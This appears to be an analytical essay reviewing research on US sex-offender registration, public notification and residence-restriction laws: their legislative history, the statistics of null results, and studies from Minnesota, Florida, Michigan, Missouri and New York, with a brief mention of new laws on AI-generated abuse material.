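# Laws on taboo harms made before the evidence: sex-offender and drug policy, and the lessons for AI

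## What the laws do and what counts as evidence for them

Sex-offender laws in the United States apply to people after they have served a sentence for a sexual offence. They must give police their address, and in many places they may not live near a school. Their names and photographs usually appear on a public website. Congress and the states built most of this system between 1990 and 2006. Criminologists have been measuring its effects for about as long, and many of them have found little or no reduction in sexual crime, but the system has kept growing. In *Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (2017), the law professor Logan finds it hard to name another government undertaking of similar cost that rests so openly on factual claims and has had so little scrutiny.

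A rule might survive the apparent failure of its evidence because legislators are afraid to change it. It might also survive because the studies were too small to settle anything, so the evidence never failed, or because the rule never depended on the evidence. The same question arises in drug law and may soon arise in the law of artificial intelligence. Legislators are now writing criminal law for AI, including law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that people make with generative models. American platforms must report CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* counts more than 182,000 reports in that year of people making such material with AI, trying to make it, or possessing it. If older laws on abhorred harms became hard to change, these could too.

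### What the rules require

Registration requires a convicted person to give police an address and other details after release, which can include a photograph, a workplace, a vehicle and online names. Registrants must confirm these details at least once a year, for at least ten years and often for life, and failing to do so is a felony. *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021) describes two purposes. Registration gives police a ready pool of suspects when a new crime occurs, and it may deter registrants who know that police are watching.

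Notification makes registry details public, now mostly through searchable websites. Neighbours who know about a registrant can keep their children away and report suspicious behaviour. States differ widely in whom they expose. When Logan wrote, Minnesota notified the public only about people it had assessed as highly likely to reoffend, while South Carolina put everyone with a listed conviction on its website for life. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, point out that notification might also deter people who are not registrants, because public exposure makes the penalty for a first offence worse. It might also backfire, since someone who can't find a job or a flat because of the website has less to lose by offending again.

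A residence restriction bans registrants from living within a set distance of schools, parks or day-care centres, on the theory that distance removes opportunities to offend. Washington State's 2005 law barred people with certain serious offences against minors from living within 880 feet (two blocks) of a school while they were under state supervision. The Washington city of Issaquah extended the distance to 1,000 feet and added day-care centres. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Issaquah ban in court, arguing that it could drive people into homelessness and make them harder to track (HeraldNet, *Sex offender restrictions spark debate*, 2005).

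Scheduling places a drug in a legal class that sets the rules for penalties, medical use and research access. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 has five classes. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs that officials judge to have a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety even under a doctor's supervision. Doctors cannot prescribe a Schedule I drug in the ordinary way, and scientists need a special registration to study one. The classification therefore makes it harder to gather the evidence that might change it, a problem with no close parallel in sex-offender law.

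### How the American laws grew

American cities began registering felons of all kinds in the 1930s, and in 1947 California set up the first statewide registry for sex offenders alone. A handful of states passed some kind of registration law, and the subject attracted little attention for forty years.

The modern laws began with two crimes in Washington State. A work-release inmate with a history of violent sexual offences murdered a young woman in Seattle, and in 1989 Earl Shriner, who had served time for kidnapping and sexually assaulting teenage girls, mutilated a young boy in Tacoma. In *The Community Protection Act and the Sexually Violent Predators Statute*, the former prosecutor Maleng traces the state's 1990 Community Protection Act to the task force the governor created after these attacks. The legislature passed the Act unanimously, making Washington the first state to let officials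 tell the public about released sex offenders.

In October 1989 someone abducted Jacob Wetterling, aged 11, in Minnesota. Under the federal Wetterling Act of 1994, states that did not set up a sex-offender registry could lose a tenth of their federal crime-fighting funds. In July 1994 a convicted sex offender living nearby murdered Megan Kanka, aged 7, in New Jersey. Her mother said Megan would be alive if the family had known about him. New Jersey passed "Megan's Law" that October. Congress passed a federal Megan's Law in 1996, which required states to notify the public about offenders or risk losing the same money. By 1999 every state had both registration and notification.

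The Adam Walsh Act of 2006, named after a murdered six-year-old, replaced the federal standards with stricter ones. It also created the Justice Department's SMART Office, whose first director, Rogers, lists the changes in *The SMART Office*. Registration now lasts 15 years, 25 years or life, depending on the offence, and registrants must appear in person up to four times a year. The standards also cover juveniles aged 14 or older who commit the most serious sexual assaults, and people whose offence was possessing CSAM. Congress added internet identifiers to the requirements in 2008 and advance notice of foreign travel in 2016, according to the SMART Office's *Legislative History of Federal Sex Offender Registration and Notification*.

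A 2024 survey in NCMEC's policy summary *Briefly* put the number of registrants at more than 972,000. Logan cites an estimate that about 12 percent of registrants are in prison or civil commitment. Prescott and Rockoff note that sexual offence rates fell during the 1990s, when most of these laws passed, and that many states acted quickly after one or two notorious crimes.

### Taboo harms and hardening

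A taboo harm is a harm so abhorred that people think it wrong even to weigh costs against benefits in public. The idea comes from psychology. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important and forbids anyone to trade against ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off is a proposal to make such a trade, for instance by putting a price on the value. Their theory predicts that onlookers will resent a decision-maker for considering the trade at all, and more so the longer the decision-maker considers it, even if the final choice is the approved one.

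In a legislature, asking how many burglaries a programme prevents per million dollars is unremarkable, but someone who asks the same question about child abuse may look as if they have a price in mind. Tetlock and colleagues add that people's actual choices may not match the sacred values they profess. No state spends its whole budget on preventing child abuse. Calling a harm taboo does not imply that people overrate it. Sexual abuse does children serious and lasting damage, and the abhorrence is deserved.

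The rule may then harden, meaning that it becomes permanent, broader and unresponsive to evaluations of its effects. Each of these changes is visible in the public record.

The first mark is that the rule has no end date. This means little on its own, since most statutes have none, but it means more where legislators wrote an end date and then removed it. Washington's residence restriction was due to expire on 1 July 2006, and the legislature had asked a task force to report on, among other things, whether such zones were effective. Before that date, legislators repealed the expiry clause by final votes of 98 to 0 and 45 to 0 (Washington State Legislature, *Final Bill Report SSB 6325*, 2006). The same bill also stopped cities from adding new residence rules of their own, but legislators gave that limit a conditional expiry date.

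The second mark is growing scope. *Washington State's Community Notification Law* (2006), a report by the state's research body, the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, traces this growth. Legislators added kidnappers to the notification law in 1997, and out-of-state students and workers to the register in 1998. They ordered a statewide website for the highest-risk offenders in 2002, extended it to the middle tier in 2003, and put kidnappers on it in 2005. Some amendments narrowed the law or improved it. One introduced a common tool for assessing risk, and another let people petition to leave the register after ten years without an offence. A count of amendments therefore cannot show growing scope unless it separates those that widened the law from those that did not.

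The third mark, that evaluations do not change the rule, is the hardest to establish. Someone must have evaluated the law and found a reason to change it, so keeping a law after an inconclusive study does not count. Logan notes that Congress did not direct the Justice Department to assess the effectiveness of these laws until 2006, twelve years after it required states to register people.

Logan thinks this hardening is not typical of criminal law, and fairly points out that states have softened other punitive laws of the 1990s, such as "three strikes" sentencing and mandatory minimums, while registration has flourished. Sex-offender law has exceptions too. Several states refused to adopt the Adam Walsh standards and gave up federal money. California replaced lifetime registration with a tiered system from January 2021, and the SMART Office has since determined that the state does not substantially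 meet the federal standards. Hardening is therefore a matter of degree, and a state can reverse it, sometimes at a cost.

### How to read a study that finds nothing

Legislators do not assign registration at random, so researchers rely on quasi-experiments, which compare people or places under different rules. The simplest kind compares people released before a law took effect with people released after. This comparison is weak because crime was falling in the 1990s, so reoffending would probably have dropped even if the law had no effect.

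Prescott and Rockoff did better by using differences in the months when states brought in their laws. This design works only if states did not time their laws to local crime trends. The legislators' haste helps here, because the timing of a law that follows one gruesome case or a federal deadline is close to accidental. Prescott and Rockoff also used differences in registry size. Massachusetts included convictions going back to 1981 and began with nearly 8,000 registrants, while Michigan began with an empty register. Any early effect of notification in a state like Michigan must come from deterring other people, because there are not yet any registrants whose conduct it could change.

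The outcome in most of these studies is recidivism, a new offence after release, which researchers measure by arrest, charge, conviction or return to prison. The choice of measure can greatly affect the reported rate. *Sex Offender Management Strategies*, Lobanov-Rostovsky's federal research review, describes two studies of supervised sex offenders with follow-ups of three to five years. In Lake County, Illinois, 28.8 percent were rearrested for a sex crime; in Virginia, 0.5 percent went back to prison for one. These figures are not directly comparable, because rearrest and return to prison are different measures and the two groups also differed in other ways. All such figures miss crimes that victims never report, and closer supervision can raise recorded recidivism simply because officers catch more offences.

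Studies often report results as odds ratios. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people subject to a rule reoffend, compared with 60 of 1,000 people who are not subject to it. The odds of reoffending are 50 to 950 (0.053) in the first group and 60 to 940 (0.064) in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.82. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of reoffending among people subject to the rule. The 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias from a badly chosen comparison group.

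Here is that invented study next to two larger ones, also invented:

| Reoffended under the rule | Reoffended without it | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.56 to 1.21 |
| 500 of 10,000 | 600 of 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| 5,950 of 100,000 | 6,000 of 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.03 |

The top row is *no evidence of effect*. Its interval includes 1, so the result is not statistically significant, and it is compatible with anything from a 44 percent cut in the odds of reoffending to a 21 percent increase. The middle row has the same odds ratio but is evidence that the rule works. The bottom row is *evidence of no effect*, or close to it, because its narrow interval around 1 rules out a large benefit.

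People often confuse the top and bottom rows. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Zgoba and Mitchell move from one row to the other within a single abstract, first describing the laws as having no "statistically significant impact" and then saying they "demonstrate no effect". Whether that step is sound depends on the width of the confidence interval. The problem is worse for sexual recidivism because recorded rates are often low, so a small study will miss even a useful effect.

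One remedy Halsey recommends is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how small an effect would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. For a taboo harm, the first step is difficult. The bottom row of the table still allows for two or three fewer reoffenders per thousand, or roughly 2,500 on a register of nearly a million people. If no one is willing to call that too small to matter, no study of any size can provide evidence of no effect, and defenders of the rule can always ask for another study.

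### Reasons that do not depend on effects

Some reasons for a rule do not depend on what recidivism studies find. One is desert, the view that a person who has abused a child deserves the burden. Another is that victims or neighbours may be owed the information whether or not it prevents anything. NCMEC calls registration of child sex offenders a "reasonable accountability measure" and suggests that public support may rest mainly on a "right to know".

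These reasons are easy to confuse with claims about a different effect. Jim Clements, who sponsored Washington's residence restriction, told HeraldNet that people wanted "security for their children, real or imagined". Feeling safer is also an effect, and a survey could test for it, even though his remark sounds like a refusal to discuss evidence.

Defending a registry as deserved punishment also creates a legal problem in the United States. The Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after their crime. In 2003 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Alaska's registry was retroactive punishment, but in 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Michigan's much harsher scheme on that ground. A state that defends its registry as deserved punishment therefore weakens its case for applying it to old convictions. Congress gave both kinds of reason. In the declaration of purpose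 at the head of the federal statute (34 U.S.C. § 20901), it undertakes "to protect the public" and also acts "in response to the vicious attacks" on a list of named victims. Researchers can test whether the law protects the public, but responding to the attacks is a different kind of reason.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An evaluation can estimate a law's effect on the outcome its researchers measured, in the places and years they studied. Administrative records are much weaker evidence of a law's effects. The SMART Office's *Recognizing the 20th Anniversary of the Adam Walsh Act* (2026) counts more than 35,800 arrests from US Marshals operations on sex offenders and about 10 million searches of the national website each month. These totals show that the system is active, but not how much crime would have happened without it. Figures that seem to count against the registry have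 the same limitation. In NCMEC's records of arrests for attempted abductions by strangers, 13 percent involved a registered sex offender. Most of those arrested were therefore not on the registry, but the number of registrants it deterred is unknown.

Surveys and votes are evidence about support. A vote of 98 to 0 could reflect sincere agreement or fear of the next election, and it takes an experiment or a secret ballot to separate the two. Statutes and court cases establish what a rule requires and when it began, but researchers often disagree about the start date. When Prescott and Rockoff compared their own dates with those in three earlier studies, all four agreed on the exact day that registration took effect in only 12 of 51 jurisdictions. Formal argument can show that acting before the evidence arrives is reasonable under certain conditions, such as when waiting would make the harm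 irreversible. The evaluations and the records are needed to determine whether a given law meets those conditions.

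## Studies of rules on where convicted sex offenders may live

The argument for residence restrictions draws on routine activity theory, which the sociologists Cohen and Felson set out in 1979. They held that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable victim and nobody present who would step in. On this view, a man who lives beside a playground sees children every day and has more chances to approach one. Huebner, Bynum and colleagues (2013) add in *An Evaluation of Sex Offender Residency Restrictions in Michigan and Missouri* that most crime happens near the offender's home and that the risk falls with distance from it.

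For a residence restriction to reduce abuse, people who reoffend against children must meet their victims close to home and near the kinds of places the law names. Living near such a place has to make reoffending more likely, and the law has to change where people live. The benefit must also outweigh any harm done by moving people, who may lose their homes or families. Researchers have tested all of these assumptions, some much better than others.

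### How reoffenders met their victims

Minnesota had no statewide residency restriction in the early 2000s, so its prison officials asked how many past crimes such a law could have prevented. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Residential Proximity & Sex Offense Recidivism in Minnesota* (2007) covers 3,166 sex offenders who left prison between 1990 and 2002. By the start of 2006, 224 of them, all men, had returned to prison for a new sex crime. The researchers read the criminal complaints and pre-sentence reports and measured distances in Google Earth.

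In the study, a crime counted as one the law might have prevented only if it met four conditions: the man approached the victim himself, not through someone he knew; the first contact was within a mile of his home; it was near a school, park, day-care centre or similar place; and the victim was under 18.

In 79 of the 224 cases, the man contacted the victim directly. In 28 of those, he did so within a mile of his home, and 16 of the 28 involved a victim under 18. None of the 16 men had met the child near a school, park or day-care centre. Eight of them had victimised a neighbour in the same block, trailer park or apartment building, and four had met the child just outside their own property.

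Nearly three-quarters of the 224 crimes involved a victim under 18. The men mostly reached their victims through other people, in 113 cases through a girlfriend, friend, co-worker or acquaintance. Often, a man started a relationship with a woman who had children. Another 32 men abused a relative. Only three men first met their victim at a park or school. Two of them lived more than ten miles away, and the third man's victim was an adult.

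Since the law would have stopped none of the 224 crimes, the true share it would stop is unlikely to be above about 1.3 percent, or three in 224, if these cases are typical. However, the review leaves out 80 reconvictions and 70 rearrests that did not lead back to prison. It also defines prevention narrowly. If the law had forced a man out of an apartment near a school, he would have had different neighbours and might never have met the child he abused, but the review still counts his crime as one the law would not have stopped. This is reasonable if he would have found another child next door to his new home, which a typical restriction does not prevent. One man quoted in *The Impact of Sex Offender Residence Restrictions* (Levenson and Cotter, 2005) said, "You can live next door to a minor but not a school."

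Other places may differ from Minnesota. Huebner and colleagues cite a review of 405 sex offenders' records, in which 7 percent had first met their victim in the kind of place these laws cover. A residence restriction could have affected at most that 7 percent, since some of those offenders will have lived far from where they met the victim.

### Whether living near a school raises the risk

Zandbergen, Levenson and Hart (2010), in *Residential Proximity to Schools and Daycares*, tested the assumption about proximity by comparing two groups of 165 registered men in Florida. Police had arrested the men in the first group for a new sex offence between 2004 and 2006, and either the old or the new victim was a minor. The second group had no new arrest. The researchers chose them at random from men who matched the first group on age, race, marital status, total prior offences, prior sex offences,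 the earlier victim's age group, and whether Florida classed them as "predators". They measured the straight-line distance from each man's home to the nearest school and day-care centre.

The recidivists did not live significantly closer to schools or day-care centres than the non-recidivists, which does not support the idea that proximity leads to reoffending. On average, the recidivists lived 4,628 feet from a school, against 5,297 feet for the non-recidivists, and 5,220 feet from a day-care centre, against 5,144. About 10 percent of the recidivists lived within 1,000 feet of a school, compared with 15 percent of the non-recidivists. The only significant difference was that 62 non-recidivists had more than one school within 2,500 feet, compared with 37 recidivists, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts.

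The percentages living within 1,000 feet of a school correspond to 17 of the 165 recidivists and 25 of the 165 non-recidivists. That gives an odds ratio of 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.33 to 1.24. With groups this small, the results don't rule out that living that close raises the odds of reoffending by roughly a quarter, but a doubling would be hard to reconcile with them.

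Existing restrictions could also bias the comparison. Florida already barred many sex offenders on probation from living within 1,000 feet of a school. If officials had kept the most dangerous men away, those still living nearby would have been less dangerous than average, and the comparison would understate the danger of proximity. Matching on criminal record and predator status reduces this bias but does not remove it. Exemptions probably made the sorting less consistent. Several men in Levenson and Cotter's survey had persuaded a court to let them live inside the zone, apparently without anyone assessing their risk.

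Studies give mixed results on whether sex offenders who abused children live closer to places where children gather. In one Arkansas county, 48 percent of men who had abused children lived near schools, day-care centres or parks, compared with 26 percent of those whose victims were adults. In Newark, New Jersey, men with child victims lived farther from schools than men with adult victims. Neither study shows why the men chose their addresses. Zandbergen and colleagues suggest that money explains much of where offenders live, because people with felony records tend to live in cheap, dense neighbourhoods where everything is close together. In Camden County, New Jersey, 88 percent of sex offenders lived within 2,500 feet of a school, park, day-care centre or church, but so did 80 percent of all households.

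### What happened in Michigan and Missouri

Missouri and Michigan began barring registrants from living within 1,000 feet of a school in the mid-2000s. Missouri's law also covered childcare facilities, and Michigan's parole authorities added a 500-foot zone around licensed day-care centres. Huebner and colleagues compared sex offenders who left prison before and after the change, and did the same for people convicted of other crimes. The restrictions didn't apply to this second group, so if reoffending changed equally in both groups, something else was probably responsible.

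To make the groups comparable, the researchers paired sex offenders with other offenders who had similar propensity scores and were going to a similar type of county. A propensity score here is the estimated probability that a person was a sex offender, given 18 facts about the person's background and criminal history. This left 1,703 people in each group in Michigan, and 2,265 sex offenders and 2,224 others in Missouri. The matching did not balance the people released before the laws against those released after, so the researchers used regression to adjust for the remaining differences.

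The table shows the unadjusted percentage of people with each outcome within two years of release, before and after the restrictions. A technical violation is a breach of parole conditions, such as failing a drug test.

| Outcome | Michigan, sex offenders | Michigan, others | Missouri, sex offenders | Missouri, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical violation | 21.2 → 21.2 | 13.4 → 8.8 | 28 → 17 | 38 → 17 |
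| Rearrest, any crime | 14.4 → 17.5 | 21.2 → 25.5 | not measured | not measured |
| Reconviction, any crime | 2.5 → 5.5 | 2.7 → 4.0 | 8 → 7 | 8 → 8 |
| Reconviction, sex offence | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

Technical violations fell among Missouri's sex offenders, but they fell more in the comparison group, to whom the restrictions did not apply, so some other change in parole is the likelier cause. Michigan's rise in rearrests among sex offenders is weak evidence that the law failed, because rearrests rose among other offenders too and the increase among sex offenders disappeared after adjustment (odds ratio 1.04). The timing results are also unclear. After the law, Michigan's sex offenders took longer to be rearrested but less time to be reconvicted, while Missouri's took longer to be reconvicted.

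The bottom row shows sexual recidivism, the outcome the laws were meant to change. Michigan had 22 new arrests or convictions for sex offences among its sex offenders, and Missouri had 32 people with new convictions. These numbers were too small to analyse, so Huebner and colleagues fitted no model to them. The study therefore provides no evidence that the laws affected sexual recidivism, but it is also far from showing that they had no effect.

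One Missouri figure favours the law. New sex offences involving children under 15 fell from nine to two, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). A supporter of restrictions could fairly call this the most relevant figure in the evaluation. But it rests on eleven cases, and there is little sign that the law changed where offenders lived, as it would have had to do to cause the drop.

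In Michigan, 23 percent of sex offenders had a first address inside a restricted zone before the law and 22 percent after. The report gives Missouri's figures as 26 and 21 percent, but its own counts (226 of 881 before, 217 of 848 after) come to 26 percent both times. The measurements are rough because the mapping software placed homes by street number instead of property line and some of the day-care centres may have closed. Still, if a law leaves as many people near schools as before, its results can show the effect of the law as the state enforced it, but not whether distance protects children.

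The journal version, *The Effect and Implications of Sex Offender Residence Restrictions* (Huebner, Kras and colleagues, 2014), concludes that small and inconsistent effects "cast doubt on the potential usefulness of the laws". That is a fair reading of the results for crime in general. The criminologist Socia went further in the title of an accompanying essay, *Residence Restrictions Are Ineffective, Inefficient, and Inadequate* (2014). For sexual crime, a two-state study with so few cases can't by itself show that the laws are ineffective.

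### New York's counties and other evaluations

Socia's own work in New York avoids some of these problems by looking at whole counties over many years. From 2005, some New York counties passed restrictions and others did not. *Residence Restriction Legislation, Sex Crime Rates, and the Spatial Distribution* (2011) and a later article compared counties with and without a restriction, and the same counties before and after they adopted one. The later article used monthly arrest data from all 62 counties over twelve years. It separated arrests of people with an earlier sex offence, whom a restriction could affect directly, from arrests of people with no earlier sex offence.

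Repeat sex crimes against children or adults did not fall, and neither did first-time sex crimes against children. Socia suggests that first-time sex crimes against adults, which did fall, did so because of general deterrence, meaning that the prospect of living under the restrictions discouraged some people from committing a first offence.

Deterrence is possible, but it is odd that only first offences against adults fell, because the restrictions are about children and a penalty that deters a first offence against an adult should also deter one against a child. Chance could also explain the result, since only one of the four outcomes tested improved. The deterrence explanation would need the same pattern in another state to be convincing. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the article gives a likely reason for the lack of effect on repeat crimes: the laws put distance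 between registrants and strangers, but most sex crimes involve people who know each other. The Minnesota cases fit that explanation well.

Socia also examined which counties adopted restrictions. Close competition between the political parties predicted adoption, but sex crime rates did not. A county was less likely to adopt a restriction if a nearby county already had one, although it might have been expected to do so to keep out people its neighbours had displaced. These findings concern why the laws pass and don't show whether they work, since a law passed for electoral reasons could still be effective.

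Evaluations elsewhere have also found no fall in repeat sex crimes. *Effectiveness of Residence Restrictions in Preventing Sex Offense Recidivism* (Nobles, Levenson and Youstin, 2012) found no significant change in sex crimes or repeat sex crimes after Jacksonville, Florida, widened its exclusion zone from 1,000 to 2,500 feet. This result applies only to the extra 1,500 feet, because the 1,000-foot zone was already in force.

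State researchers in Iowa counted 913 charges for sex offences against minors in the year before the state enforced its 2,000-foot law, then 928 and 1,095 in the two years after. As Socia has pointed out, those totals mix registrants with first-time offenders, so they could hide a fall among registrants. *State Residence Restrictions and Forcible Rape Rates* (Socia, 2015) found higher rates of reported rape in states while a restriction was in force, but the same objection applies. Most people who commit rape in a given year may never have been on a registry, so the finding is weak evidence that restrictions do harm.

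All of these places already had a registry when the residence restrictions took effect, so the before-and-after comparisons estimate what a restriction adds to registration and supervision, not what it would do alone. Together, the comparisons make a large benefit unlikely. A small benefit remains possible because convictions for repeat sex crimes are rare and the samples were modest. The Minnesota review gives a better reason to doubt even a small benefit, because it shows that the crime these laws were written to prevent seldom happens.

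### Lost housing, homelessness and absconding

In a dense city, a residency restriction can cover almost all housing. Zandbergen and Hart mapped more than 137,000 residential properties in Orange County, Florida, and found that 95 percent were within 1,000 feet of a school, park, day-care centre or school bus stop. A 2,500-foot zone would have left only 37 properties in the county outside it.

Levenson and Cotter surveyed 135 sex offenders at two Florida treatment centres. Of these, 28 percent said they had moved out of a rented apartment because of the 1,000-foot rule, 22 percent said they had moved out of a home they owned, and 44 percent said they could not live with relatives who would have supported them. Two respondents said the rule helped them avoid temptation. The sample was not random, and people living under a rule have an interest in describing it as harmful. In a later survey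 in Broward County, Florida, 39 percent of respondents said they had spent at least two days homeless or staying with someone else.

In interviews with 141 sex offenders in Michigan and Missouri, 80 percent described trouble finding housing. One man's parents bought a house for him to live in on his release, after a city engineer measured it at about 1,090 feet from a high school. The corrections department measured 992 feet, so he could not live there.

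The evidence from official records is more mixed. Huebner and colleagues found no large shift of registrants into rural areas. In Michigan, sex offenders released after the law were more likely to move three or more times than those released before it, and frequent moves make them harder to supervise. But the researchers had no figures on how often other parolees moved before and after the law, so a general rise in moving could explain the difference.

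Residence restrictions might increase crime if they make housing unstable. Zandbergen and colleagues cite a study of more than 6,000 offenders in Georgia in which each move was associated with a 25 percent increase in a parolee's risk of rearrest, and a California study in which unstable housing was the strongest predictor of absconding. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, concludes that restrictions may compromise public safety. That is plausible, but these studies don't prove that moving causes crime, because people in crisis tend both to move house and to break the law.

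The most direct evidence comes from North Carolina, where Kang followed sex offenders and other offenders released before and after a 1,000-foot residence restriction took effect. After the law, sex offenders became more likely than the comparison group to receive new convictions for violent and property crimes, with no change in sex offences. Those who could not return to their old homes were more likely to move into poverty and then to receive a new conviction. Huebner and colleagues caution that Kang did not correct for differences between the groups, so the results are cause for concern but not settled.

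Zandbergen and colleagues point out that residence restrictions control where offenders sleep but not where they go during the day, when children are out. They prefer bans on loitering near schools and playgrounds, which would not restrict where offenders live. Huebner and colleagues would apply residence restrictions only to offenders whom a risk assessment identifies as dangerous, and relax them for those who comply. Both proposals fit the evidence better than a blanket residence ban, though neither group had tested its proposal.

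### Where the rules stand

The laws spread while this research was coming out. Levenson and Cotter counted 14 states with restrictions in 2005. By 2014, Huebner and colleagues put the number at 33, and Florida alone had more than 150 local ordinances. Such growth in scope is a sign of hardening, although many of the laws passed before most of the evaluations existed.

Courts have upheld some of these laws and blocked others. In 2004 a federal judge in Iowa blocked the state's 2,000-foot law, partly because no research linked proximity to reoffending. A federal appeals court deferred to the legislature's judgement and reversed that decision the next year in *Doe v. Miller*, and Iowa began enforcing the law. In 2015 California's Supreme Court ruled in *In re Taylor* that the state could not apply its restriction to every registered parolee in San Diego County, because doing so had greatly increased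 homelessness and made parolees harder to supervise. The same year New York's highest court, in *People v. Diack*, struck down a county restriction of the kind Socia had studied. It did so because state law already governed the subject and counties had no power to add to it, not because of any finding about effectiveness.

Legislators in a few places have loosened these rules. Iowa narrowed its 2,000-foot rule in 2009 to people convicted of more serious offences against minors, and added limits on loitering. Michigan removed the 1,000-foot school zones from its registry law, effective March 2021, after losing in federal court. Elsewhere many restrictions remain, and police still have trouble tracking registrants who are homeless. In *Electronic Monitoring of Homeless Sex Offenders*, a paper for the Cicero Institute, a policy group, Reynolds and Kurtz (2026) note that courts have long accepted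 most special restrictions on people convicted of sex offences.

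## Studies of sex-offender registries and public notification

Residence restrictions are meant to keep registrants away from children. If registries work, it is because someone learns about a person's conviction and behaves differently as a result. Registration gives that information to the police, and notification gives it to the public. There are good reasons to expect the two to have different effects, but most evaluators have treated them as a single policy, partly because many states adopted them close together.

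### Why the two laws might pull apart

Prescott and Rockoff start from a simple model of crime in which a potential offender responds to the chance and severity of punishment, the effort of reaching a particular victim, and how attractive crime is compared with a law-abiding life.

Registration mainly raises the chance of punishment for people already on the register. That chance should rise most for offences against neighbours and acquaintances, because local police know which registrants live nearby. Registration should have much less effect on people not on the register, because few of them are likely to know or care about it.

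Notification could deter people who have no conviction. It makes offending harder for registrants when neighbours are watching, but it could also leave them with less to lose by reoffending. The model does not predict which effect on registrants is larger.

Police records rarely show whether the offender was on a registry, so Prescott and Rockoff relied on differences in registry size. A law's effect probably comes from registrants if it grows with the size of the registry, and from other people if it doesn't.

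### Fifteen states, two opposite effects

Prescott and Rockoff applied this method to 328,260 sex offences recorded by police in 15 states. They compared each police agency's monthly figures with its own figures at other times, and adjusted for nationwide changes, local incomes, demographics and other crime. On average, there were 9.17 reported sex offences a year per 10,000 people, and the register held about 16 people per 10,000.

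| What changed | Change in reported sex offences per 10,000 people per year | Whose behaviour it probably reflects |
|---|---|---|
| A registration law starts, with nobody registered | +0.36 (not significant) | People not on the register |
| One more registrant per 10,000 people | −0.098 | Registrants |
| A notification law starts, with nobody registered | −1.17 | People not on the register |
| One more registrant per 10,000 people, added effect of notification | +0.082 | Registrants |

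The second row suggests that registration with the police reduces reoffending, by about 1.1 percent of all reported sex offences for each extra registrant per 10,000 people. The third row suggests that the threat of public exposure deters first offences, by about 12.8 percent. According to the last row, notification cancels most of the benefit of registration, possibly because publicity makes registrants more likely to reoffend.

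Whether notification reduces crime overall therefore depends on the size of the register. With 4.7 registrants per 10,000 people, adding notification prevents about 0.78 offences per 10,000 people a year. With 16 registrants, it adds about 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two effects cancel out at 1.17 divided by 0.082, or about 14 registrants per 10,000 people. The national register now holds roughly twice that, so if the relationship stays linear at that size, notification now causes more offences than it prevents.

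The pattern across victims fits this account fairly well. As registers grew, offences by neighbours and acquaintances fell significantly. Offences by strangers did not change, so registrants do not seem to have switched to strangers, as some critics had feared they would. As more names became public, however, offences by neighbours and acquaintances rose by about the same percentage as offences by relatives and strangers. They should have fallen if notification protected people by warning them.

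Prescott and Rockoff also ran the same analysis on six crimes that these laws should not affect, including car theft and forgery. Only two of the 24 estimates were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and neither matched the pattern for sex offences. The estimated deterrent effect is less robust, falling by more than half, to 0.51 offences per 10,000 people, when they allowed each state its own trend over time.

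Police can also only record what victims report. A mother may not report her partner for abusing her child if doing so would put the family's address on a website, and the resulting fall in recorded crime could be mistaken for deterrence. Prescott and Rockoff could not rule this out. But the initial fall in reported offenses under notification was at least as large, in percentage terms, for strangers as for family and friends. If families' silence were the main cause, the fall should have been smaller for strangers.

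The size of the registration effect is also hard to believe. At 16 registrants per 10,000 people, the second row of the table implies that registration prevents about 1.6 offences by registrants, or a sixth of all reported sex offences. Yet in New York about 95 percent of sex-offence arrests involved people with no earlier sex offence. If other states are similar, registrants commit too small a share of sex offences for registration to prevent a sixth of the total. They may commit a larger share of unsolved offences, but it is safer to trust the direction of this result than its size.

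### Following people after release

In *Sex Offender Registries*, Agan (2011) used three data sets and found little sign in any of them that registries improve public safety. In the first, she compared states over time and found that reported rapes did not fall after registries opened or went online. In the second, she followed sex offenders released from prison in 15 states in 1994, some of whom did not have to register because their state had no such law yet. In the third, she mapped crimes in Washington, D.C., and found that knowing where registrants lived did not help predict where sex crimes would happen.

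The 1994 releases are the most useful of the three for measuring reoffending. Zgoba and Mitchell calculate from Agan's data that people who had to register had almost the same odds of rearrest for a sex offence as people who did not (odds ratio 1.01, 95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.22). If the groups were otherwise comparable, registration is unlikely to have cut those odds by much more than 16 percent. Most of these people faced registration without full public notification, at least at first, so the result is evidence against the benefit that Prescott and Rockoff attribute to registration. It does not refute their finding, because a register that helps police catch reoffenders could raise arrests while crime falls.

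The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. Agan and Prescott (2021) review this research, including their own work, in *Offenders and SORN Laws* (SORN stands for sex offender registration and notification). They report that when Agan used the register's size to separate the two groups, she too found signs that online notification deterred first offences and increased reoffending.

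Letourneau, Levenson and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of South Carolina's Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policy on Adult Recidivism*, followed 6,064 men with sex-crime convictions from 1990 to 2004, for an average of 8.4 years. Of these men, 490 (8 percent) faced a new sex-crime charge and 299 (5 percent) had a new conviction. Registration status did not predict recidivism in any of the researchers' models, which accounted for how long each man had been free to reoffend.

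Although this is one of the larger studies of its kind, it could not detect a modest benefit. The precision of such a comparison depends mostly on the number of reoffenders. With 490 of them, a reduction would have to be about 16 percent to reach statistical significance even in a perfectly balanced comparison, and larger in a real one. The study is therefore good evidence only against a dramatic effect.

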